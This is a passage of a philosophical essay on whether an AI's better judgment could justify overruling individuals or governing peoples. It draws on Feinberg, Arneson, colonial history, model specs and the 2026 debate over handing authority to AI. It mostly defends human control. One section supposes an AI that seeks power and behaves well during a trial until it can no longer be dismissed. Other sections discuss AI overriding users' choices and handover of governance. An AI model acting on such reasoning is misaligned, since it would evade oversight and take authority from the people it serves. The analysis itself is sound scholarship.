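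Higher status for AIs could still shrink what Nina has authority over. Feinberg says a sovereign person controls her body, her home and some breathing space, and the size of that space depends on what other people need. If one AI's projects counted for as much as those of a thousand people, a planner who weighed everyone's interests fairly might well take Nina's garden for a power line and then her house for a data centre, but would have no better claim than before to choose her husband.

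## What does respect for persons cost when an AI judges much better?

If Nina keeps the right to manage her savings when an AI would manage them better, she will sometimes lose money she could have kept. Bob may lose years of life by refusing his feeding tube. People who believe in a right of self-determination have always had to accept losses like these, but the losses are larger and easier to measure when an AI judges much better than the person does.

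### Can the right be absolute?

Arneson calls a right to autonomy strong if no combination of reasons could ever justify acting against it, and weak if other reasons can outweigh it. "Weighty" is a better word for the second kind, since a right that gave way only to prevent a disaster would count as weak but still settle nearly every case.

His objection to absolute rights starts from the fact that some violations do very little harm. A man's right to his property covers a spare shirt button as well as his house. A man who has fallen from a tall building still has a right not to be shot two seconds before he hits the ground, though the bullet would deprive him of almost nothing. Violations of the right against paternalism also range from minor ones, such as seat-belt laws, to serious ones, such as theocracy.

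Arneson argues that this right should not be treated as absolute, even though nobody else suffers when others respect it. The person's own loss can still be enormous and the interference very slight, and he thinks insisting on the right even then is fanaticism. Suppose an AI controls the gate to a cliff path and could hold it shut for one minute while a deadly gust passes. If the right were absolute, the AI would have to open the gate for a walker who knows about the gust and wants to go through anyway.

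Feinberg usually handled such cases by finding some other reason for the interference. He could support a law that makes hikers wear red in the hunting season because some hikers would otherwise wear brown without thinking, because the public pays for hospitals, and because hunters who shoot someone suffer too. Arneson removes these reasons by imagining hikers who all know the danger, enjoy it, and must buy insurance to cover their own treatment, and hunters who would feel no guilt. He still finds the law obviously sensible, though only the hikers' own good is left to justify it.

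Someone who shares that reaction has to give up the absolute right but can keep a weighty one. How often that right would give way to a much better judge depends on how much good overruling people would do.

### The price of Nina's mistakes

Suppose Nina picks the better of two options 80% of the time, and an AI picks it 98% of the time. Call the difference in value between the two options the stakes, S. If the AI decides in her place, she can expect to gain 0.98S − 0.80S, or 0.18S.

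We can give her right to decide a fixed weight, equal to a loss of £900. Nobody can really price a right, but a number lets us compare the right with the gain from overruling her. If Nina is choosing a phone contract and the better one is worth £100 more to her, overruling her gains £18, which her right easily outweighs. If she is choosing a pension and the better one is worth £50,000 more, overruling her gains £9,000, ten times the weight of the right. The gain equals the weight of the right when the better option is worth £5,000 more.

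Further progress in AI would not change that figure much. An AI that is right 98% of the time can improve by at most two percentage points, and even a flawless one can't gain more by overruling Nina than her error rate multiplied by the stakes. The table gives the stakes above which overruling her would be the better choice.

| How often Nina is right | AI right 98% of the time | AI always right |
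|---|---|---|
| 60% | £2,368 | £2,250 |
| 80% | £5,000 | £4,500 |
| 90% | £11,250 | £9,000 |

If Nina is right 80% of the time, making the AI perfect lowers the balancing point by a tenth, while halving her mistakes more than doubles it. Once an AI is nearly always right, how much is lost by respecting people depends mainly on how often they are wrong and how much is at stake.

People who choose badly lose more when their choices are respected. If Leo is right only 60% of the time, he loses more than twice as much by deciding for himself as Nina does on the same decisions. Arneson argues that benefits should count for more when they go to people who are worse off, and bad choosers tend to be worse off, so he would give Leo's losses extra weight.

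The high-stakes result depends heavily on giving the right a fixed weight. Deciding whom to marry is a much bigger part of running your own life than choosing a phone contract, so the right may weigh more when more is at stake. If it weighed a quarter of the stakes, even a perfect AI would not be justified in overruling someone who is right 80% of the time, because doing so would gain at most a fifth of the stakes on average. Arneson's examples avoid this problem because wearing a seat belt can save a driver's life while barely reducing the driver's control over how to live. His argument is therefore much stronger for letting an AI overrule people about seat belts than about marriage. It is also easier to believe that the AI is right 98% of the time about seat belts.

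The calculation also changes if the AI overrules Nina only when it disagrees with her. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree about 21% of the time, and the AI will be right in 92% of those disagreements. Each intervention then gains 0.85S on average, so on this calculation overruling her is better whenever the stakes exceed £1,060. This arrangement seems better for Nina because she makes most of her decisions herself, but Feinberg would say that she has only home rule, because each decision is hers only as long as the AI agrees with it.

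### Telling her instead

An AI that knows which pension is better could tell Nina. If its advice raised her chance of choosing the better one from 80% to 95%, overruling her would gain only 0.03S. For the £50,000 pension decision, that would reduce the cost of respecting her right from £9,000 to £1,500, and she would keep all of her authority.

Advice makes the conflict rarer but doesn't end it, because £1,500 is still more than £900. Advice can't help when there is no time to give it, or when someone like Bob has heard it, understands it and disagrees.

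Advice can also replace a person's judgment without anyone overruling them. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied people who treat language models as all-knowing authorities on personal questions, such as whether to leave a job or a partner. In 68,000 prompts from public collections, this became more common between 2023 and 2026, and younger users did it more. Trends were similar in 140,000 prompts donated by 52 volunteers. People often hadn't noticed they were doing this, and were unhappy about it when they saw the analysis.

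Those volunteers kept all their rights, but some were no longer deciding much for themselves. Cheng and colleagues blame both the models' behaviour and people's ideas about AI, and suggest designing answers that help users think. But an assistant that makes Nina work through the options might get her to only 90%, while one that tells her which button to press might get her to 98%. Laukkonen and colleagues would leave that choice to her, and let people pick between a system that just follows instructions and one that develops their abilities over time.

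### Keeping her good off the scales

A defender of Nina's right could also refuse to weigh it against her own good. The right may instead exclude her good as a reason for overruling her, just as a candidate's need to pass an exam, even if real, is not a reason for the teacher to give a higher mark. Arneson himself describes the right as one that "rules out action for certain reasons", namely the interferer's view of what would be good for her.

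If the right works like this, a better AI makes no difference, because it only adds to a consideration that doesn't count. Small gains can't add up to a reason for taking over either. If an AI took over Nina's shopping, it might save her £18 on each of a thousand purchases, but the total of £18,000 would be no more of a reason to take over than the first £18.

One reason a person's good might not count against their right comes from the philosopher David Velleman, whom Arneson discusses. Velleman thinks a person's dignity is a value in them, not a benefit to them. What is good for someone matters only because they matter, so balancing their dignity against their welfare would be a kind of category mistake. But Velleman uses this idea to defend Kant's view that it is wrong to end one's life to escape pain, so respect for dignity doesn't obviously mean letting people do as they please.

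Exclusion probably has limits too. If the teacher learned that a tyrant would shoot everyone who failed, she should raise the marks. Likewise, the AI at the cliff path should perhaps keep the gate shut. Anyone who accepts such limits is back to a weighty right, though ordinary gains don't count against it at all and it gives way only near catastrophe. Rejecting the limits leaves the charge of fanaticism unanswered.

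### When someone else bears the risk

None of this protects a surgeon who wants to go on operating when a machine would lose half as many patients. Feinberg's personal domain covers self-regarding decisions, and her decision affects her patients. Surgery may be her life's work, but that doesn't give her a right to expose them to a needless risk.

Her patients, by contrast, have a right to choose a human surgeon and accept the extra danger, on Feinberg's view, provided the surgeon is willing. Human surgery could therefore survive because patients want it. A judge has an even weaker claim to the job than a surgeon, since defendants, victims and the public all have a stake in the sentence. They might have good reasons to want a human who can answer for it, but the judge could not keep the job just because he enjoys deciding.

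Drivers are the most familiar example, because pedestrians don't consent to the risks drivers impose on them. In *When human beings are like drunk robots*, Sparrow and Howard (2017) argued that it would be unethical to sell driverless cars that aren't safer than human drivers, but that human driving will become unethical once driverless cars reduce the risk to third parties. Sparrow told the motoring publication GoAuto that anyone who took the wheel from a better autopilot would raise the risk to him, and that steering wheels should therefore be removed by law.

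Bhargava and Berkey (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, also compared ordinary driving in such a future to driving drunk. They would ban the production, sale and purchase of new standard vehicles, and they pointed out that the main reasons for compulsory vaccination would support compulsory use of driverless vehicles. If anything, the case for compulsory driverless vehicles is easier to make, because people drive on public roads, whereas a vaccine goes into the body, which is at the centre of Feinberg's domain.

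This seems to conflict with the idea that a racing driver's greater skill doesn't entitle him to take the wheel from an ordinary motorist. But nobody could have supplied every motorist with a racing driver, whereas a company can copy software into every car. Once a safer driver is available to everyone at little cost, the extra risk that human driving poses to pedestrians is harder to justify. People would still get where they were going, and those who love driving could do it on private tracks with others who accept the danger.

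The argument depends on how safe driverless cars are and which human drivers they are compared with. Suppose that in every 10 million miles on the same roads, human drivers injure people outside the car 10 times on average, and driverless cars 5 times. The human average includes drunk, exhausted and newly qualified drivers. If careful drivers cause only 4 injuries, banning all human driving would make their journeys more dangerous for people outside the car. A careful driver could fairly ask the state to ban only the bad drivers. That objection fails if driverless cars cause only 1 injury, or if the state can't tell who will be careful.

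Keeping a human in charge as a precaution may not help. Sparrow and Howard think driving systems that rely on human supervision are likely to be dangerous when ordinary people use them in real traffic.

### Which decisions are "life-critical"?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the *New York Times* in February 2026 that people will really want AI to take over in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". Mills (2026) reports in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that Amodei has also said there will be many cases where people want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. According to Mills, Amodei and others reason that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases, prevent disasters or protect people from themselves better than any human can, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters of this view point to self-driving cars.

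The danger that human drivers pose to pedestrians supports replacing them with self-driving cars, but it doesn't support letting an AI make Bob's decision about the feeding tube. Both Bob's decision and an air traffic controller's are life-critical, but if a controller refused to give way to a much safer system, passengers who never agreed to the extra risk could die. Letting an AI decide for Bob would be hard paternalism. The same is true of overriding anyone's choice to protect them from themselves, unless the choice is not voluntary enough.

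Amodei's remark about staying in charge also needs a justification. If people should sometimes keep control even though they decide worse than the AI, their authority in those cases must come from something other than better judgment, perhaps their status or the value of choosing for oneself.

### What AI companies tell their models

AI companies already have to tell their models how to treat users whose choices look unwise. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Claude to respect the user's right to decide about things "within their own life and purview". In their example, if a user wants a software bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix the bug the user's way. If a woman were planning a dangerous solo climb, the same principle would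 have Claude warn her about the route and then help her prepare.

The phrase "their own life and purview" sounds like Feinberg's personal domain, which suggests a status-based ground. But Askell and colleagues also want Claude to treat users as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them", which makes ability part of the reason. Jackson combined status and ability in much the same way when he decided JB's case, and the combination fits the threshold view best. Neither phrase requires users to judge better than Claude.

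The right of self-determination seems weighty but not absolute. Askell and colleagues list autonomy as one of five things for Claude to balance. Another is the user's long-term wellbeing, which they want Claude to care about without being paternalistic.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) described the AI assistant as a tool and aimed to "maximize users' autonomy" as far as was safe and feasible. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists human agency among the five core values of the new version, published in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This is close to Mill's argument that people develop by making choices, which is based on the good results of choosing.

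Another passage in the new version is closer to a status-based ground. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's warning that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants risks "paternalism or worse". If a user may come to regret an angry email, the model can point this out and help the user reflect. But OpenAI says the model must not treat its prediction of a user's eventual choice as a choice the user has made. The passage makes no exception for accurate predictions. If a model were 98% sure that Nina would regret her choice of pension, it could tell her so, but the choice would still be hers.

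Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The angry email is also an easy case, since a warning takes almost no effort and the user can usually apologise. A harder case would be a man with a heart condition who understands the danger and wants help planning a three-week fast. Supporting his agency would conflict with minimising harm, which is also one of OpenAI's five values.

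A model that refuses to help the man fast does not stop him from fasting, just as a surgeon who declines to operate does not violate a patient's sovereignty. But the company decides what its models will refuse. If it makes them refuse for the user's own good, it acts more like a hospital that forbids willing surgeons to operate. The fewer alternatives the man has, the closer this comes to overruling him.

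OpenAI gave a further reason for restraint in March 2026, when it explained why it does not want models to pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative. It said that it values human autonomy, and that training models to obey or disobey according to the company's view of what is good for society would leave it "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This worry concerns the company's power, so it applies however well users decide. A more accurate model would not remove it, because OpenAI would still have chosen what counted as a right answer.

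## Does better judgment entitle anyone, human or machine, to govern a people?

Colonial governments often justified ruling other peoples by claiming to have better judgment. Mill gave one of the best-known defences of such rule in *On Liberty*, where he wrote that "despotism is a legitimate mode of government in dealing with barbarians", provided that the despot aimed to improve them and succeeded. He was not a neutral observer, since he had worked for thirty-five years at the East India Company, which governed much of India.

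But Mill did not think greater wisdom was enough to make someone a rightful ruler. He thought despotism was no longer justified once a people could improve through free discussion, even if someone else still knew better. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he imagined a good despot with "superhuman mental activity" who managed all public business while everyone else stayed passive. A very capable AI would fit this description better than any king has. Mill thought this arrangement would be bad for the people even if the despot governed well, because they would have no reason to think about public questions and would lose the ability to do so.

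### Peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves"

After the First World War, the victors took charge of Germany's colonies and large parts of the Ottoman Empire. *Article 22 of the Covenant of the League of Nations* placed peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves" under the "tutelage" of "advanced nations". These nations, called mandatories, would govern on the League's behalf, with powers that depended on the territory:

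- *Former Ottoman communities.* The League provisionally recognised some of them as independent nations, but a mandatory would advise and assist them until they could stand alone.
- *Central Africa.* The mandatory ran the administration, and had to allow freedom of conscience and suppress abuses such as the slave trade.
- *South West Africa and some Pacific islands.* The mandatory governed them under its own laws, as part of its own territory.

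Some of the reasons given for the last arrangement, such as a small population or a border with the mandatory, have nothing to do with how well people can govern themselves. The article also didn't describe any test that a people could pass. Each mandatory reported annually to the League on the territory it governed, and a permanent commission examined the reports. South Africa kept control of South West Africa until 1990, when the territory became independent as Namibia.

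The article also attributed these peoples' difficulties to the "strenuous conditions of the modern world". The advanced nations had done much to create those conditions, so they had a better case for helping these peoples than for governing them.

In 1960 the UN General Assembly rejected this way of thinking. The United Nations' *Declaration on Granting Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples*, a chapter of its yearbook, describes the debate over what became Resolution 1514. Forty-three African and Asian countries proposed that a lack of political, economic, social or educational preparedness should never be "a pretext for delaying independence". Britain, Australia and New Zealand saw colonial rule as a necessary transition and wanted to treat each territory according to its circumstances. Britain said that 29 of its territories had fewer than a million people each. According to United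 Nations minutes from around that time, Iran's delegate recalled that several powers had for years tied independence to a certain economic, social and educational level, which Iran had never accepted.

The resolution passed by 89 votes to 0, with 9 abstentions, including Britain's. The Assembly voted down a Soviet amendment that would have required independence for every colony by the end of 1961. The British delegate pointed out that the Soviet Union had itself absorbed Lithuania, Estonia and Latvia.

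American states applied tests of fitness to individual voters. Under Mississippi's 1890 constitution, a man who wanted to vote had to read a section of that constitution, understand it when someone read it to him, or give a reasonable interpretation of it. The registrar, almost always white, chose the section and judged the answer. Louisiana had a similar test until 1965, when the Supreme Court struck it down in *Louisiana v. United States*. Justice Hugo Black called it "not a test but a trap." Registrars there had failed Black applicants who were much better educated than the registrars were.

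### A bad test or a bad principle?

Someone who thinks only competent people should govern can still condemn all of this. A registrar who fails a professor is not measuring competence. Colonial powers had a stake in finding that their subjects were not ready to govern themselves, because they would have lost a colony if they had found otherwise.

In *Lassiter v. Northampton County Board of Elections* (1959), the Supreme Court allowed literacy tests if officials applied them fairly. Ten years later, in *Gaston County v. United States*, it accepted that even an impartial test could be discriminatory where the authorities had given Black children worse schools. In 1970 Congress suspended literacy tests throughout the country, including in places with no history of abusing them.

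United Nations Resolution 1514 calls for the transfer of all powers "without any conditions or reservations", which rules out even an honest test of preparedness. The word "pretext" alone might have suggested that the resolution ruled out only dishonest claims about preparedness. The preamble calls the right of peoples to freedom and sovereignty "inalienable", which treats the right as a matter of status.

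The historical record is strong evidence that nobody who profits from the answer should judge whether others are fit to govern themselves. It can't show that fitness is irrelevant, because the tests of fitness were so far from honest. Rejecting the principle that self-government depends on fitness, as well as its abuse, takes a moral judgment about an honest test, which history did not supply.

Suppose an honest commission had forecast that a colony's income per person would grow by 3% a year under foreign officials and 1% under its own. After thirty years, people would be about 80% richer under the foreigners. Kwame Nkrumah, who led Ghana to independence in 1957, had a newspaper whose motto was "We prefer self-government with danger to servitude in tranquillity." He could have accepted the forecast and still demanded independence. Anyone who agrees with him thinks that passing even an honest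 test of competence would not have entitled the foreigners to stay.

### Do citizens have a right to competent voters?

Nkrumah was defending a people against outsiders. Voters within a people also have power over each other, so his defence doesn't show that everyone should have a vote.

The philosopher Jason Brennan compares voters to jurors in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011). A defendant has a complaint against jurors who ignored the evidence or convicted him out of prejudice, since they have power over his life and liberty. Brennan thinks citizens have a similar complaint against ignorant or irrational voters, because the state will force everyone to live with the result.

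Jason Brennan's *Against Democracy* (2016) discusses several kinds of epistocracy, or rule by those who know more. In one, which he calls government by simulated oracle, everybody votes, takes a quiz about politics and gives some demographic details. Statisticians then estimate how the whole public would have voted if everyone had done well on the quiz.

Suppose the 1,000 voters on an island called Norrey are deciding whether to build a flood wall. Of the 600 tenants, 120 pass the quiz. Of the 400 homeowners, 280 pass. Among those who pass, 75% of tenants and 25% of owners want the wall. Among those who fail, 40% of tenants and 30% of owners want it.

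| Method | Support for the wall |
|---|---|
| Count every vote | 38.8% |
| Count only people who pass the quiz | 40% |
| Estimate the vote if everyone had passed | 55% |

Counting only people who pass the quiz would give owners 70% of the votes, though they are 40% of the voters. The estimate corrects for this, but using it would mean approving a wall that most islanders voted against. The estimate also assumes that tenants who failed would agree with the tenants who passed if they knew more. They might not, if the people who pass share some bias that nobody has thought to measure.

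An AI might make such estimates very accurately, or it might govern Norrey itself. Brennan's comparison with juries gives the islanders some protection. A defendant can demand competent jurors but not the best in the world, so a better AI would not in itself give anyone a complaint against competent voters. However, Brennan also values democracy as a tool, for its results. If the AI reliably produced more just laws, he would seem to have little reason to prefer the voters.

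### Does anyone know what a people wants?

The American political scientist Robert Dahl argued against rule by experts, which he called guardianship, in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989). He presumed that each adult is the best judge of their own interests unless there is a compelling case to the contrary. He also feared that guardians would use their power for their own benefit, as rulers have usually done when other people had no vote.

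A sufficiently good AI would undermine much of this defence. It could know better than the islanders how to achieve what they want, and could perhaps predict what each of them would choose. If it were unbiased, Dahl's fear about selfish guardians would not apply.

Knowing what each person wants is still not the same as knowing what a people wants. Suppose Norrey can afford a clinic, a school or a wall, and its voters fall into three equal groups:

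- The first group prefers the clinic to the school and the school to the wall.
- The second prefers the school to the wall and the wall to the clinic.
- The third prefers the wall to the clinic and the clinic to the school.

Suppose two-thirds of an island's voters prefer a clinic to a school, two-thirds prefer the school to a wall, and two-thirds prefer the wall to the clinic. The French mathematician Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785. An AI that knew every voter's preferences would still need a rule for combining them, such as giving more weight to people who care more strongly or to those who are worse off. Different rules would favour different islanders, and more accurate predictions would not show which rule to use.

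A defender of AI rule could answer that one rule is fairest and that a wise enough AI would know which. That may be true, but the islanders would have to trust the AI's judgment of fairness, which they could not check as they could check a flood forecast.

### "What makes you boss?"

The American philosopher David Estlund accepts in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that some people know better than others how to govern, but he denies that this gives them any authority. He replies to such people, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He argues that a claim to rule must be acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and that people could reasonably object to any proposed list of the wise.

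This argument works well against human experts, whose skill at governing is always open to dispute. It would work less well against an AI if no reasonable person could deny that the AI governed better. Estlund would then need another reason for keeping it out of power.

*Epistocratic Paternalism* also concedes that, although knowing better is not enough to justify taking charge of a person or a country, the ban on doing so is unlikely to be absolute. Taking over is plausibly justified if one party's competence is low enough and the other would do sufficiently better, which may be part of the reason adults can govern children. A people's right to rule itself does not settle how large the difference must be.

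Even an enormous improvement in AI would satisfy only half of this condition. The AI would do much better than Norrey's voters, but their own competence would not have fallen. Their right to govern themselves would be in danger only if "low enough" meant low compared with the AI, or if AI made public affairs too complicated for them, as it might make Nina's savings too complicated for her.

### Who could certify a better ruler?

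An AI could have better judgment and be unbiased without anyone being able to know it. Norrey could let the AI make 300 major decisions as a trial. An AI that caused a disaster in 1% of its decisions would still have about a 5% chance of completing the trial without one (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), and a 63% chance of causing at least one in the next hundred decisions.

The trial would also take place while the islanders could still dismiss the AI. If the AI wanted power for some purpose of its own, it would have good reason to behave well until they could no longer dismiss it. A spotless record would therefore be weaker evidence of how it would behave as a permanent ruler than as a temporary one.

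Whoever ran the trial would need to understand government and have nothing to gain from the result. The company that built the AI would profit if it passed. Another AI could run the trial, but somebody would have to certify that one too. The League's commission faced a similar problem when it had to judge the mandatories by their own reports.

The islanders could certify the AI themselves, which would take some political competence but less than governing does. Aristotle observed that the guest is a better judge of a feast than the cook. Similarly, voters who could not design a flood wall can tell whether their homes have flooded. This is a good reason to let an AI do much of the work of government while voters judge the results, but the arrangement works only if they can still dismiss the AI.

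### The dispute over handover

By late 2026, people in and around the AI industry were publicly debating a handover, a deliberate transfer of lasting authority over society's direction from humans to AI. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes talking with someone who builds AI at one of the big companies. He did not want AI to rule permanently, but saw no other option once superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, existed. According to Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Teslo estimated that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover.

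The blogger Scott Alexander is more favourable to the idea. He treats the state as something like a service provider, which suggests judging a government by what it delivers. Teslo discusses an essay of his that sets out several versions of handover. She thinks he prefers one in which people first satisfy themselves that a godlike AI is fully aligned (roughly, that its aims are good) and then ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". If government is only a service, people have no more reason to resent a better ruler than a better electricity company. However, people who can switch electricity companies could not replace an AI that had taken permanent charge of the world.

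Teslo objects that it is hard to see what democracy would mean in a world governed by an AI, or at what point most of humanity would consent to it. This objection rests on status, since it would apply even if the AI governed very well. She also doubts that anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent. A reliable way to check would remove that doubt, but consent would still be needed.

The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports a lecture by Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures. He said that his industry largely accepts that AI will come to run governments and companies, and sees this as inevitable rather than good. Ball "despises" this consensus. In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay adapted from the lecture, Ball says his views are his own and not necessarily OpenAI's.

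A forecast that AI will rule gives it no right to rule, just as a forecast that an army will win gives the army no right to the territory. Ball also doubts the forecast, because people who believe it would once have predicted higher unemployment with AI this capable. But he conceded that if companies run by AI began to outcompete human ones, many of liberalism's basic principles might have to be abandoned. If rights rest on status, people would not lose theirs by being worse at business, though they might well lose the power to defend them.

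On 25 November, Mills reported for Axios, citing people familiar with internal discussions, that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also described an old Anthropic slide, made public by a lawsuit, that called the company's vision a "utopia ruled by god in a box". She attributes to Amodei and others the argument that refusing to give up control becomes irrational once AI does better, which is close to the comparative view.

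Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He compared the issue to old arguments about autocracy and said that greater efficiency would not justify giving up self-determination. Nkrumah could have said the same. The reply is status-based because it grants that the autocrat might be more efficient. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had mixed views about letting it complete tasks such as designing a cancer drug.

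It is disputed whether this settles his position. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he had not addressed his earlier remarks, including a 2024 prediction that AI systems would be "the leaders" and would order humans around. Mills's fuller account shows that the prediction was about AI in the role of a professor supervising researchers, so it is poor evidence about government. The Anthropic chief's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is more relevant. It describes, as one possible future, an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people.

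In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements and doubts that the slide went through full corporate approval. Williams does not believe the denial. He thinks support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

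Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, applies the demand for consent to the decision to build AI in the first place. He argues that AI companies are racing to build machines that will replace people, and that nobody voted for this. In his view, a company can't claim to respect democracy merely by promising that voters will control the machines later.

On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing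 each one.

The proposal seems to use status to explain why people should stay in control, and competence to explain whether they can. A wider gap between people and AI makes it harder for people to monitor what the AI does, but gives the AI no better claim to rule them. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, but a good score would not show that a model was honest or fair. The company does not say where the first limit should be or who would check that developers keep to it.

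Mowshowitz is not convinced that any company can keep its promises about human control. He thinks most AI companies know people don't want to hand over control but have no better plan. The only better alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligent AI.

### May a people vote to give up power?

Amodei wants legitimate democratic processes to govern AI, but a democratic process could choose to hand power to AI. In the 1960 debate, the American delegate argued that Puerto Rico's people did not want independence and had freely chosen to associate with the United States. If peoples may "freely determine their political status", as Resolution 1514 declares, it seems they may choose to let someone else make many decisions for them.

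Yet the same resolution calls their right inalienable, which normally means its holders can't give it away. The two ideas are compatible if a people may hand over authority but must be able to take it back. The British government gave the Bank of England control over interest rates in 1997 because it expected the Bank to set them better. Ministers still set the inflation target, and Parliament can change the law. Dahl thought people could delegate decisions to experts in this way without giving up final control.

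Feinberg might allow a people to go further, since he accepted that a person could choose slavery and that Canada could vote to join the United States. But while a person who gives up their freedom binds only themselves, a parliament that gives up a people's freedom, even unanimously, binds citizens who may not have wanted this.

A legal power to take authority back may not be enough. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within twenty years no human will understand finance, politics or science. If Norrey's voters could repeal their handover but did not know how to run the island afterwards, they would probably never use that power.

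If the right to self-government depends on competence, a people can lose it through disuse. Suppose a group of islanders are competent when they hand authority to an AI, but lose their political skills over forty years because they never use them. They would then have no right to take authority back, and the AI's success would have produced the incompetence that justified its rule. If the right depended on their status instead, they would keep it and could reasonably demand help in relearning how to govern.

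An AI that people can dismiss may govern less well than one they can't, because voters might panic and remove it a year before a painful policy began to work. That risk is a good reason to slow voters down, perhaps by requiring two votes a year apart, but a much weaker reason to take away their power to remove it. Without that power, nobody could correct the mistake if they had misjudged the AI.

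### Dissenters and later generations

Suppose 600 of Norrey's 1,000 voters turn out for a referendum on handing over government permanently, and 312 vote yes. That is 52% of the votes cast, but fewer than a third of all voters have chosen a ruler for everyone. People who lose an ordinary election can try to win the next one, which gives them some reason to accept the result. Dissenters on Norrey would never have another chance. Requiring a larger majority would mean fewer dissenters, but the remaining ones still couldn't reverse the decision.

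The island could let dissenters leave, though this would be worthless if the same AI governed everywhere else. It could exempt them from the AI's decisions about matters within their own lives, such as medical treatment, but not from its decisions about taxes or war. On these shared matters, dissenters' best protection is the right to campaign to take power back. Supporters of the handover would lose little by granting this, since the AI could keep governing as long as most people wanted it to.

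Children and people not yet born would have no vote in the referendum. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning each generation may use it but not bind the next. Using mortality tables, he concluded that no law should last longer than nineteen years without renewal. A handover could also expire after nineteen years unless renewed.

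Every generation lives under constitutions it never voted for and with harm it can't undo. Refusing to hand power to an AI could also bind later generations, and many of them might die if the AI would have prevented a plague. But unless a catastrophe comes first, people who refuse can usually change their minds later, which they couldn't do after handing over power for good. A renewal vote would also give later generations little real choice if nobody on Norrey could still run the power station or draw up a budget, so the generation that handed over power would owe them the training to take it back.
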